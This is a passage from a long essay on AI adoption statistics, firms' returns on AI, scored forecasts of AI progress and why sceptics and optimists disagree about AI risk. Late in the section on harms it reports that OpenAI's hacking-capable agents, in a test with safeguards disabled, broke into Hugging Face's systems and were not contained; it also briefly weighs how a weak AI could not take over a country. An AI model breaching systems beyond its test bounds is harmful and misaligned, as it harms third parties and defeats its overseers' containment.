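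In October 2026 the Census Bureau changed its wording again. President Trump had ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", so the Bureau began asking firms whether they used "Super Intelligence or SI", and explained that this was formerly known as AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, wondered whether the new language would affect the results. In the first results after the change, the share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, while the share answering yes hardly changed. A shopkeeper who uses a chatbot to write adverts might well hesitate to call it super intelligence, but nobody has shown that the new name caused the rise.

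Firms also miss some of their employees' AI use. If a worker uses AI for the job, the firm in a sense uses it too, so the share of workers at AI-using firms should be at least as high as the share of workers who use AI. But in November 2025, 35% of workers said they had used generative AI for work in the previous week, while the Census Bureau's figure for firms, which covered two weeks, was 32%. Some firms must have failed to report use by their staff, unless government employees, whom the business survey leaves out, use AI far more than other people.

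Gallup found a similar mismatch when it asked employees about their own use of AI and their organisation's. Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* reports that in February 2026 half of employees used AI in their job at least a few times a year, but only 41% said their organisation had adopted it. Some managers don't know about this use, and others may not count a free chatbot in an employee's browser as something the company uses. Allen doubts that hidden use explains much of the difference between surveys, since so many executives report AI use. That argument is good for the executives' survey but weaker for the Census Bureau's.

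### How often people use it, and for what

In March 2026 about 55% of American workers said they had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 tasks, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026). Of these, 30% hadn't used it in the previous week and 24% had used it every day. That works out at about 38% of all workers using AI in the previous week and 13% using it every day.

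Other surveys agree closely. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives a weekly figure of 39.2% for the second quarter of 2026. Gallup's daily figure was also 13% in February and rose to 16% by August. These surveys used different questions and samples, so their agreement is a good reason to trust these numbers more than any single adoption rate.

AI's share of working hours is much smaller. Workers used generative AI for 6.3% of their total working time and estimated that it saved them 2.2% of their total working time. For a 40-hour week, that averages about two and a half hours of use and 53 minutes saved across all workers. The saving is self-reported, and in METR's first trial programmers thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

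The most common uses are ordinary office tasks. In the Census Bureau's survey of workers, 37% had used AI to look for information or technical help, and about a third had used it to write, to come up with ideas or to summarise and translate. Workers with degrees used it more. For example, 46% had used it to interpret, translate or summarise information, compared with 16% of those with no education beyond high school.

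AI companies can see what people do with their products instead of asking them. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a study by OpenAI and outside economists published in September 2025, found that more than 70% of messages had nothing to do with work and only about 4% were about programming. Anthropic's Economic Index report from the same month found that 36% of Claude conversations were about coding and mathematics. Someone who studied only Claude would probably overestimate how much people use AI for programming.

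Anthropic also compared people chatting with Claude with businesses that had built it into their own software. Claude did the task outright in 77% of the business uses and about half of the chats. These studies are more than a year old, and the shares have probably changed since coding agents improved. But the difference between chatting and built-in use still matters, because software can call a model thousands of times a day without any employee thinking that they are using AI.

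Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a July survey of 1,106 employed Americans about ten common tasks. Among people who do each task, the share using AI for it ranged from 25% for keeping records to 57% for designing software and computer systems. AI usually did only part of the work. Even in software design, only 10% said it did all or nearly all of the task.

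People reported saving time in 37% of cases where AI did part of a task, and in 53% of cases where it did most or all of the task. Handing over more of the work may save more time, but people may also hand over whole tasks only when AI is good at them.

### How hard AI would be to remove

Few adoption surveys cover what would happen if AI disappeared, so the evidence on dependence is mostly indirect. Some of it comes from Epoch AI's survey, in which 20% of workers said AI now handled at least one task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. Going back could be slow and expensive if the contractor has found other clients. But the 20% includes workers who reported only one such task, so it doesn't mean that AI has replaced one worker in five.

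Dependence on AI is probably greatest at the leading AI companies, where AI now writes most of the code. This share overstates how independently AI works, because a programmer who types one sentence and accepts 50 lines in return has written almost none of the code but may have made the most important decision. Removing AI would still be very disruptive, since people would have to maintain by hand the much larger volume of code these companies now produce.

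Other organisations have found AI easy to remove. In 2024 McDonald's ended a test with IBM of software that took spoken orders at more than 100 American drive-throughs, and employees went back to taking the orders themselves. Customers had posted videos of the software getting their orders wrong.

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank in Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. In August the bank apologised and reversed the cuts, which it could do because the staff were still there. A company that discovers the same mistake two years after its experienced staff have left will find it much harder to fix.

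### Which decisions AI makes

Many smaller European companies use AI, but they leave few decisions entirely to it. EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) reports on an October Eurobarometer survey of small and medium-sized firms, which also covered automated systems for managing staff. While 42% of the companies used such technology, 90% said that people make the decisions, and only 2% of decisions were fully automated. Nearly half didn't trust AI or automated systems with decisions about staff.

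These answers may understate AI's influence. In the same survey, 61% of companies said AI helped them take decisions, and 36% used it or similar systems to monitor performance and productivity. A manager who approves every shift a program suggests is still officially making the decisions. To judge the program's actual authority, researchers would need to know how often managers reject its suggestions and whether they have the time and information to notice a bad one.

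Since 5 October 2026, a state-approved pilot in Utah has let an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* in Becker's Hospital Review. Nolla says this is a first in the United States. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions.

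The acne system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, and doctors supervise it less as it handles more patients. A doctor must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a doctor reviews the decisions afterwards. From then on, a doctor checks only a weekly sample.

This arrangement should reveal common mistakes but may miss rare ones. If the AI made a serious mistake with one patient in 500, the chance of seeing no such mistake would be 82% among the first 100 patients and 37% among all 500. That may be acceptable for a skin cream, but the same schedule would be much less reassuring for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose.

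The Utah pilot reaches far fewer people than ChatGPT does. But Nolla's AI can issue a prescription for acne, while a patient who asks ChatGPT still has to get one from someone else.

### What firms get in return

*The GenAI Divide*, the study that Marcus had cited, concluded that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI, which has become the best-known figure on returns. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's NANDA project published the study in July 2025. They reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences. News reports often turned the finding into a claim that 95% of pilots had failed.

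The paper's own numbers don't support that version. Of the organisations studied, 60% had looked into AI tools built for a particular task, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put a tool into successful use. The other 95% therefore includes the 80% that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, a quarter succeeded. For general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, 50% of all the organisations had run a pilot and 40% had succeeded, or four-fifths of those that tried.

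The evidence had other weaknesses. The researchers counted a tool as successful if users or executives had noticed a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, so they relied on impressions instead of financial accounts. Five per cent of 52 organisations is fewer than three. NANDA also develops technology for AI agents, and the paper recommended more adaptive tools of that general kind.

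The paper also found that employees at more than 90% of companies regularly used personal chatbots for work, although only 40% of companies had bought a subscription. If those employees finished their work sooner, the benefit wouldn't appear as a return on any official project. So the 95% figure is poor evidence that AI is useless, though the paper suggests that companies had trouble with specialised tools.

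A much larger survey, *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), also found small returns. It covered nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Of their firms, 69% used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of only an hour and a half a week.

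This may be consistent with workers' reports that AI saves them time. An executive would find it hard to notice a saving of about 2% of working hours among everything else that affects a firm's results. Employees may also spend the saved time resting or on tasks that don't add to output. Most of the three years also came before the coding agents of late 2025.

The executives expected AI to have a larger but still modest effect in future. On average, they predicted that over the next three years it would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%. Employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

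Colajanni (2026), in *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, reported more encouraging results. In European data from 2021 to 2025, higher AI adoption went with higher labour productivity, most clearly for image recognition and process automation. Neither necessarily involves a chatbot, so the result is little evidence about the products Newton was defending. Colajanni used a fixed-effects regression, which removes differences that stay the same over time, such as one country always being richer than another. This method can't rule out that businesses doing well in a particular year had more money to spend on AI.

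Only 3% of organisations exceed their targets for saving money through productivity, according to research by the consultancy Gartner that Știrile ProTV reported in October 2026. Like the 95% figure, this one could easily be misread, because an organisation that meets its target exactly doesn't exceed it, and a profitable project can miss an ambitious target. Gartner also found that 38% of companies had overspent on AI projects and that 85% planned to invest more the following year. Those planning to invest more may be satisfied with the results or afraid of falling behind.

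### Do sceptics deny that AI is widespread?

When Newton published his essay, available figures could be cited both for his view and for the view that AI had hardly spread. In the third quarter of 2024, 28% of American workers had used generative AI for work in the previous week. At about the same time, fewer than 6% of firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services.

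Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* argued from the business figures in late 2025 that business use was flatlining and that demand looked "surprisingly flimsy". The Census Bureau's figures for the largest firms had fallen, but they came from the old question about producing goods or services, which missed much of what offices do with AI. Under the broader question, the rate at the largest firms rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 41% in October. The article fairly described the numbers available at the time, but it is no longer a good guide to adoption.

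Newton's main opponents mostly didn't argue that few people use AI. Marcus accepted that students and programmers use language models heavily, and he worried about armies using them. Karpf feared that institutions would come to depend on AI before anyone had fixed its flaws. In Disconnect, Marx complained that critics often go unheard until a technology's harms are "too obvious to ignore". All three objected to how AI was spreading, which implies that they thought people were using it. Zitron is the clearest exception, since he denied that generative AI had a mass market.

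Newton was therefore right that AI was spreading quickly, but mostly wrong that his critics denied it. His phrase "embedded in our systems" also suggests that those systems depend on AI and give it authority, and his user counts aren't evidence of either. His example of a bank using AI to catch scams comes closer to showing this, because such a system may block a payment before anyone looks at it.

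The sceptics' objection that AI has spread before it is reliable is harder to test with adoption statistics. The objection seems strongest where use is informal. Utah requires doctors to check an AI's prescriptions before the state gives it more freedom, but most offices have no similar rule. In Epoch AI's survey, workers used 66% of AI outputs with minor edits or none. Many of those outputs were probably fine, but the survey didn't check them for mistakes.

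## Whose predictions have held up

Old forecasts offer another test of Newton's charge, because people who underestimate AI should keep being surprised by new models. They also test whether his own side overestimates AI, since it would then keep being disappointed.

People tend to remember the most striking forecasts and forget the rest, so a fair comparison needs a scoring rule. A common one is the Brier score. A forecaster gives a probability *p* that something will happen by a certain date. Once the date has passed, *o* is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, and the penalty is

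(*p* − *o*)²

A forecaster who is certain and right on a question gets a penalty of 0, one who is certain and wrong gets 1, and one who says 50% gets 0.25 either way. The score is the average penalty over many questions, so lower is better.

### One gold medal

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people made predictions about threats to humanity, including AI. Some were experts, and others were superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events. They were asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025 and the experts gave 8.6%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

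The superforecasters' penalty is (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95, close to the maximum of 1. The experts' penalty is about 0.84. A forecast of 50%, which requires no knowledge of AI, would have received a penalty of 0.25.

But one event can't settle who forecasts better. If 2.3% is the right probability for each of 43 events, about one of them should happen. If exactly one does, a forecaster who says 2.3% every time gets a total penalty of about 0.98, and one who always says 50% gets 10.75. The first forecaster does far better overall, despite doing much worse on the event that happened.

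A single correct prediction can be just as misleading. In July 2026 somebody posted a story online in which the Riemann hypothesis is proved on 21 November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the organisations behind Lean and mathlib endorsed the actual proof on that day. But in the same story, Gödel's theorem, one of the most secure results in logic, is refuted the following February.

More questions make a fairer test, as long as they don't all depend on the same thing. The tournament also asked about three AI benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long passages). The superforecasters put the chances of AI reaching the scores it did at 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. If these results and the gold medal were independent, and the probabilities were right, all four would happen together about once in 32,000 times. But all four depended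 on progress in language models. If they were as closely linked as possible, the chance could be as high as 2.3%. The superforecasters clearly underestimated language models, but the four results were closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones.

The experts did better on these benchmarks, with 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. Over the 38 questions with known answers, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. So the superforecasters weren't pessimistic about new technology in general. Individuals in both groups were also no more accurate than a simple program that extrapolated existing trends.

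### Forecasts that were too low

Most forecasts of AI's abilities since early 2025 have been too low, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Benjamin Todd argued in March 2025 that AI might well reach human level by 2030. That August he joined a forecasting panel and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel predicted a lower score. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% in September 2026.

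Todd has an interest in this conclusion, because readers had accused him of believing AI companies' hype in his original article. But he made the panel forecasts before the results were known, and he includes his own failures.

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR, raised her forecast within weeks of making it. On 14 January 2026 she guessed that by December the best model would have a 50% time horizon of 24 hours on METR's software tasks, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's at roughly 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence (2026) Cotra called her software forecasts "much too conservative", and she raised her guess to over 100 hours.

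If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, as METR estimated in November, it would grow from 12 hours in February to about 80 by December. That would make her first guess much too low and her second a little high. It may be impossible to score either guess exactly, because METR's original tasks can't reliably measure horizons that long.

AI has advanced in mathematics faster than nearly everyone expected. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast for AI solving a problem as hard as the Riemann hypothesis was about 2054. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the predicted date for a proof of the hypothesis was in the 2040s as recently as July, and was still 2035 just before Alpöge announced one. Mowshowitz warns that many Metaculus users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier.

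Knowing a lot about mathematics or AI didn't help much. Five weeks before the announcement, Tao suggested "maybe 2050". Claude put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05%, and wrote that any figure above 0.5% would be badly miscalibrated. Matt Schwartz did better. In December 2024 he bet the mathematician Daniel Litt, at even odds, that a proof would come by the end of 2026, and he won $200.

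Some gamblers may then have overcorrected. Within a week, the odds on a betting market that someone would settle P versus NP, another famous problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. The problem asks whether every puzzle whose answer is quick to check is also quick to solve. Mowshowitz thought 5% was too low but called the jump an overreaction.

The psychologist Steven Pinker has doubted several generations of models. In an open letter to him, Alexander lists Pinker's statements from 2019, 2022 and 2023. In 2022 the two men discussed GPT-3's failure to work out how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to the two already there. Alexander expected larger models to overcome such failures, and Pinker guessed they wouldn't. GPT-4 could do the sum. In 2023 Pinker noted that models couldn't infer that a person alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and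 wrote "I doubt it will improve exponentially".

Alexander is an opponent and chose the quotations, but Aaronson (2022) gave a similar account at the time in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*. Aaronson wrote that he and Alexander were more impressed by GPT-3's abilities, while Pinker and Marcus were more impressed by its blunders. Pinker's 2022 guess was specific enough to call wrong. His 2023 remark is harder to judge because he gave no measure or date.

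### Forecasts that were too high

In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Both deadlines have passed, and hospitals still train and employ radiologists. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the forecast as missed.

Hinton made a prediction about software and drew a conclusion about jobs. Even if a program reads scans better than a radiologist in a test, a hospital still needs someone to discuss the result with other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for mistakes.

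Promises of self-driving cars failed in a similar way. In April 2019 Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla started its first robotaxi service in June 2025, in one city, with a few cars and an employee riding in each. Another company, Waymo, had offered the public driverless rides since 2020, but only in limited areas. Cars could drive themselves, but companies needed far longer than Musk expected to make them safe and put them on ordinary streets.

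Of the five forecasts that AI Forecast Ledger had settled by September 2026, only the gold medal came true. Besides Hinton's, the failures were:

- Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025
- Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025

The site collects the loudest predictions, so one in five isn't a fair estimate of how often enthusiasts are right. Marking forecasts as hits or misses also treats one that comes true six months late the same as one that never does. Amodei's prediction looks better in 2026 than it did at its deadline, at least inside the leading AI companies, where AI now writes most of the code. Todd thinks the leaders of AI companies have been only slightly too optimistic, and that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

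Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made some of the most ambitious forecasts in *Situational Awareness*, an essay from June 2024. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* marks him wrong for expecting secret algorithms to give American companies a lasting lead, because Chinese models were only about three to six months behind. AI revenue was also well short of the roughly $100 billion a year he had suggested. His prediction of AGI by 2027 is still open.

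### How *AI 2027* is doing

*AI 2027* contains enough numbers and dates for its creators to check it regularly. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. The scenario's rush to superintelligence starts 21 months after publication and finishes after 33. At 65% of the speed, it would start after 32 months, in late 2027, and finish after 51, in mid-2029.

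Progress was slower than the scenario predicted in several areas. It predicted that AI would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, but the best score was 74.5%. It also predicted that a leading AI company would be worth $500 billion by June 2025, a value OpenAI reached in October. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. The scenario also described agents as impressive in theory but unreliable in practice, which was broadly right.

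The worst result was for how much AI speeds up AI research, where progress was only 17% of what the scenario predicted. Kokotajlo explained in a comment on Second Thoughts that this was mostly because he and his colleagues had overestimated the initial speed-up. Suppose they thought AI made research 1.3 times as fast in April 2025 and would soon make it 1.6 times as fast, but the true figures were 1.1 and 1.35. Measured from their mistaken starting point, the gain would be 0.05 out of an expected 0.3, or 17%. The actual gain would be 0.25, not far below the 0.3 they predicted.

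By August 2026 the estimated pace had risen to between 70% and 90%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The scenario's predictions for mid-2026 had been less accurate than the rest. China hadn't merged its AI projects into a national effort, and the leading American companies were less secure than predicted. But revenue was growing faster than predicted. Todd notes that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

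Then the measure that had been furthest behind the scenario moved ahead of it. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's study of Anthropic to calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level the scenario reached five months later. Even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given this less than a 4% chance, so their recent forecasts had been too cautious. But the calculation depends on METR's estimate of the total acceleration, which is very uncertain.

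The forecasters graded their own predictions, and the result depends on how they are averaged. In February, averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories would have given a pace of 75% or 84%. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which the forecasters thought should count for less.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the *AI 2027* scenario was built around Kokotajlo's modal year, the single most likely one, although his median had already moved to 2028. The gap can be larger. A forecaster who gives 25% to 2027, 20% to 2028, 15% to 2029 and 40% to later years has a mode of 2027 but a median of 2029. So if events run slower than *AI 2027*, that alone doesn't show that Kokotajlo's beliefs were wrong.

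### Which forecasts can be scored

Kokotajlo owes part of his reputation to *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario he wrote in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Introducing *AI 2027*, Alexander said that it reads like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed. It predicted some events too late, with AI mastering the board game Diplomacy in 2025 and America restricting chip exports to China in 2024. Both happened in 2022. Kokotajlo has also acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared.

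As a general description, Kokotajlo's scenario has held up better than almost anything the sceptics wrote at the time. But he gave no probabilities for most of it. People also still read it because its predictions turned out well, and they have forgotten most of the other scenarios from that year.

Marcus's best-known forecast is the title of an essay from March 2022, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". It set no deadline and no measure of what would count as a wall. If Marcus meant that deep learning would stop producing much more capable systems, he was wrong within about a year, when GPT-4 came out. If he meant that these systems would go on inventing facts and making silly mistakes, he was right for years. He was more clearly wrong about mathematics. Todd says that Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw AI's recent progress in mathematics, and that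 Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

Marcus has done better with predictions that had a date. Around the end of 2024, he predicted that 2025 would not bring AGI and that agents would get a lot of hype but remain far from reliable outside narrow uses. Both predictions held up fairly well, and *AI 2027* said almost the same thing about agents.

Marcus has also bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI will be able to do fewer than eight of ten specified tasks by the end of 2027. One task is turning mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check, which AI is already doing. Another is writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.

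To get a Brier score, a forecast needs an outcome that people can check, a deadline and a probability.

| Forecast | Checkable outcome | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters on the gold medal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cotra on the time horizon | Yes, until METR's tasks became too easy | Yes | Yes |
| Schwartz on the Riemann hypothesis | Yes | Yes | Only that he thought it worth an even bet |
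| Musk on robotaxis | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hinton on radiologists | Partly | Yes | No |
| *AI 2027* | Yes, for its numbers | Yes | No |
| Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario | For a few events | Yes | Rarely |
| Pinker's 2023 remark | No | No | No |
| Marcus on the wall | No | No | No |
| Marcus's bet with Brundage | Mostly, though some tasks need judges | Yes | Only what the odds imply |

It's hard to know how much credit a forecast deserves if it doesn't include a probability. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That 48% hit rate would be poor if the events had seemed nearly certain, but excellent if each had seemed to have a one-in-five chance.

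### Does one pattern fit?

Some sceptics have been wrong about AI's test results, and some enthusiasts have been wrong about its deployment. Pinker and the superforecasters expected too little of AI on tests, while Hinton and Musk expected it to change hospitals and streets sooner than it has. Todd agreed with most forecasters that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and so far it hasn't.

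*AI 2027* overestimated AI's score on a test and underestimated revenue. So did people who answered a survey about AI progress in 2025, which Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses. The AI Futures Project says the respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, when the result was 81%, and underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two.

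Cautious forecasters have also been wrong about deployment. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year in revenue by the end of 2026, but the two passed $100 billion by July, according to Todd. Most forecasters on his panel thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%. Zitron also wrongly claimed that generative AI had no mass market.

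"Deployment" can mean people using AI or AI replacing whole occupations. Forecasts about sales and use have mostly been too low, while forecasts about replacing occupations have mostly been too high. A person can subscribe to a chatbot in a minute, but replacing a radiologist or a taxi driver may require new equipment, a regulator's approval and someone to take responsibility for mistakes. This distinction fits more of the cases, although Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast is an exception. It would be unwise to rely on it much, since anyone who already knows the outcomes can usually find a pattern in them.

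Some of the institute's tournament questions will provide a better test when their answers are due in 2030. One is how many people in rich countries will be in work or looking for it. Another is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance of that at 1%, and experts put it at 9%.

Karpf thinks mistaken forecasts deserve less leniency when powerful people make them. The Brier score is calculated the same way whoever makes the forecast. But if Altman is wrong about agents, investors may lose billions and companies may have dismissed staff they still need, whereas few people lose anything if Pinker is wrong about the next model. The head of an AI company can also raise money with a bold forecast long before anyone can check it.

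Karpf's rule should also apply to forecasts that are too low. A minister who assumes that AI has stalled, for example, could leave hospitals unprepared for better cyberattacks. But being strict about past errors is of limited help in judging the biggest predictions. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the questions settled so far was almost unrelated to how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100.

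### Forecasts for 2027

In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. If it does, a forecast of 65% will get a penalty of about 0.12 and a forecast of 35% will get about 0.42. If it doesn't, the penalties will be reversed.

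According to Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Earlier in the year, the median forecast on Sentinel's blog for AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task was 2039, though the definitions may differ. Mowshowitz was more cautious in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thought many people were only now making changes they should have made months earlier, and that some were going too far.

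Forecasters should respond to evidence, so large revisions aren't necessarily a bad sign. Revisions that always go in the same direction are more worrying, because the forecaster could have anticipated the next one. Kokotajlo has revised in both directions. His median date for AGI moved from 2029 to 2027 during 2022 and then to 2028 in early 2025, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. His date for AI that can replace a company's programmers later moved back to late 2029, then came forward to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

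The new forecasts apply only if nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. If companies or governments do what Amodei proposed in September, a lack of major advances in 2027 won't show whether the forecasters were wrong. Without a slowdown, the forecasts will be much easier to test than some earlier ones. In the August update, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead each gave a range of dates for AI that can replace a company's programmers. Lifland gave it a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after October 2070.

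## Why the camps talk past each other about risk and usefulness

Karpathy thought people disagreed about AI because they had used different products. Two people using the same model on the same day can also reach opposite conclusions if only one of them can check its work.

### One model, two fair descriptions

If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and nobody checks the steps, it will complete a task that needs 20 correct steps about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Someone who lets it pay 20 bills a month will find a mistake in almost two months out of three.

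An AI model might solve a very hard mathematical problem on only 10% of its attempts. If a program can tell a right answer from a wrong one, the user can run the model 50 times and keep an answer that passes. The chance that all 50 independent attempts fail is 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.5%, so the user gets a solution over 99% of the time. Sceptics and optimists can therefore both be right about this model, because nobody should trust it to pay bills, yet it solves problems most people couldn't begin.

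Checking would help with easier work too. If a person noticed each wrong step as it happened and had the model redo it once, the 20-step task would succeed about 95% of the time. But some mistakes, such as a payment to a stranger's account, can't be undone, so the person has to catch them beforehand.

The calculation for 50 attempts assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others. A 10% success rate could also mean that the model solves one problem in ten every time and never solves the rest, in which case 50 attempts are no better than one. Real models fall somewhere in between, as GPT-5 did on METR's two-hour tasks.

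The check also has to be strict. Suppose the model is right 10% of the time, and the checker accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. About 8% of the answers it accepts will be wrong. If it accepts 10% of the wrong ones, the share rises to 47%, because most of the answers it checks are wrong. A Lean checker almost never accepts a false proof, but a tired manager skimming a report may well miss an error.

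In many jobs, the person who uses the AI also has to check its output. In *AI Is Too Consequential For Half-Baked Lefty Critiques*, Singal describes using Claude as an editor. He finds it very good, largely because his long experience lets him tell good suggestions from foolish ones. He thinks the results could be disastrous if someone with almost no experience of writing or reporting relied on it in the same way. He also says that anyone who doesn't find the technology revolutionary is being obtuse or lacks the expertise to judge. But his own account implies that a beginner who finds Claude much less useful than he does could be right about what it can safely do for a beginner.

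### Harm from AI that fails and from AI that succeeds

People who talk about "AI risk" can mean nearly opposite things. AI can do harm by failing at a job someone relied on it to do, which is what Karpf feared. It can also do harm by succeeding, for example by helping a criminal break into a hospital's computers. A more accurate model reduces the first kind of harm and can increase the second.

The *Los Angeles Times* column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) describes a deadly failure. At the start of the war with Iran, the United States bombed a primary school, killing as many as 180 people, most of them girls. According to the column, the military had relied on AI to identify the school as a target. People made the final decision, but the admiral in charge had praised AI for doing in seconds what used to take hours or days, which also leaves less time to notice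 a mistake.

OpenAI's agents were good enough at hacking to break into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI failed to contain them. The Los Angeles Times reports that OpenAI had deliberately disabled safeguards for the test. It quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who blames "the humans who failed at engineering safe testing conditions". She is probably right about who was responsible, but a less capable model in the same badly designed test would have done less damage, so the agents' ability was also part of the cause.

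Newton's charge of phony comfort depends on people reasoning that AI is weak and therefore safe. That inference is bad for at least two reasons. One is that damage depends on how much people let a system decide, so harm from failure can grow while the technology improves. A program that is wrong 1% of the time makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 decisions. If its makers cut the error rate to 0.1% and customers then trust it with a million decisions, it makes 1,000 mistakes.

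The other reason is that an attacker can often try again. A computer either lets an intruder in or keeps them out, so the attacker can easily and reliably tell whether each attempt worked. A model that succeeds one time in ten may therefore be very useful to a thief, even if an accounts department would have no use for it. Alarms and blocked accounts can, however, limit the number of attempts.

Inferring safety from weakness works better for harms that need many difficult steps in the physical world. A would-be attacker can't easily test 50 versions of a virus, and may not discover a mistake for weeks. An AI that often lost track of long plans would also find it hard to take over a country. In these cases weakness offers some protection, but only until the models improve.

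Most of Newton's named opponents don't reason this way. Marcus, for example, is afraid of AI because he thinks it is weak. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he warned in March 2026 that governments had begun to use AI in war, and that its unreliability could accidentally escalate a conflict and kill thousands or even millions of people.

Someone can also think AI is very powerful without fearing that it will end humanity. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, Mounk interviews Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur and Stanford lecturer who has suggested that we may already have something like AGI. Kaplan nevertheless puts extinction by AI in the same category as an alien invasion, which he can't rule out but doesn't worry about. The comparison is poor, because companies are spending vast sums to make AI more powerful, while no similar effort is making an alien invasion more likely.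 But his position is consistent, because a machine can be extremely capable without the aim or the opportunity to kill everyone.

### Who counts as an expert

These confusions became very public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity this decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, confirmed this and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligent system, which means making it pursue the goals its developers intend. His post had 37 million views when Marcus reproduced it a day later.

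Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that the warning was old. Bostrom had published a bestselling book about the danger in 2014. Prospect found it odd that a 27-year-old "junior researcher" had caused such a panic, and dismaying that so few journalists had asked how he could know. Interviewers seemed to assume that the people who make a technology understand its future best.

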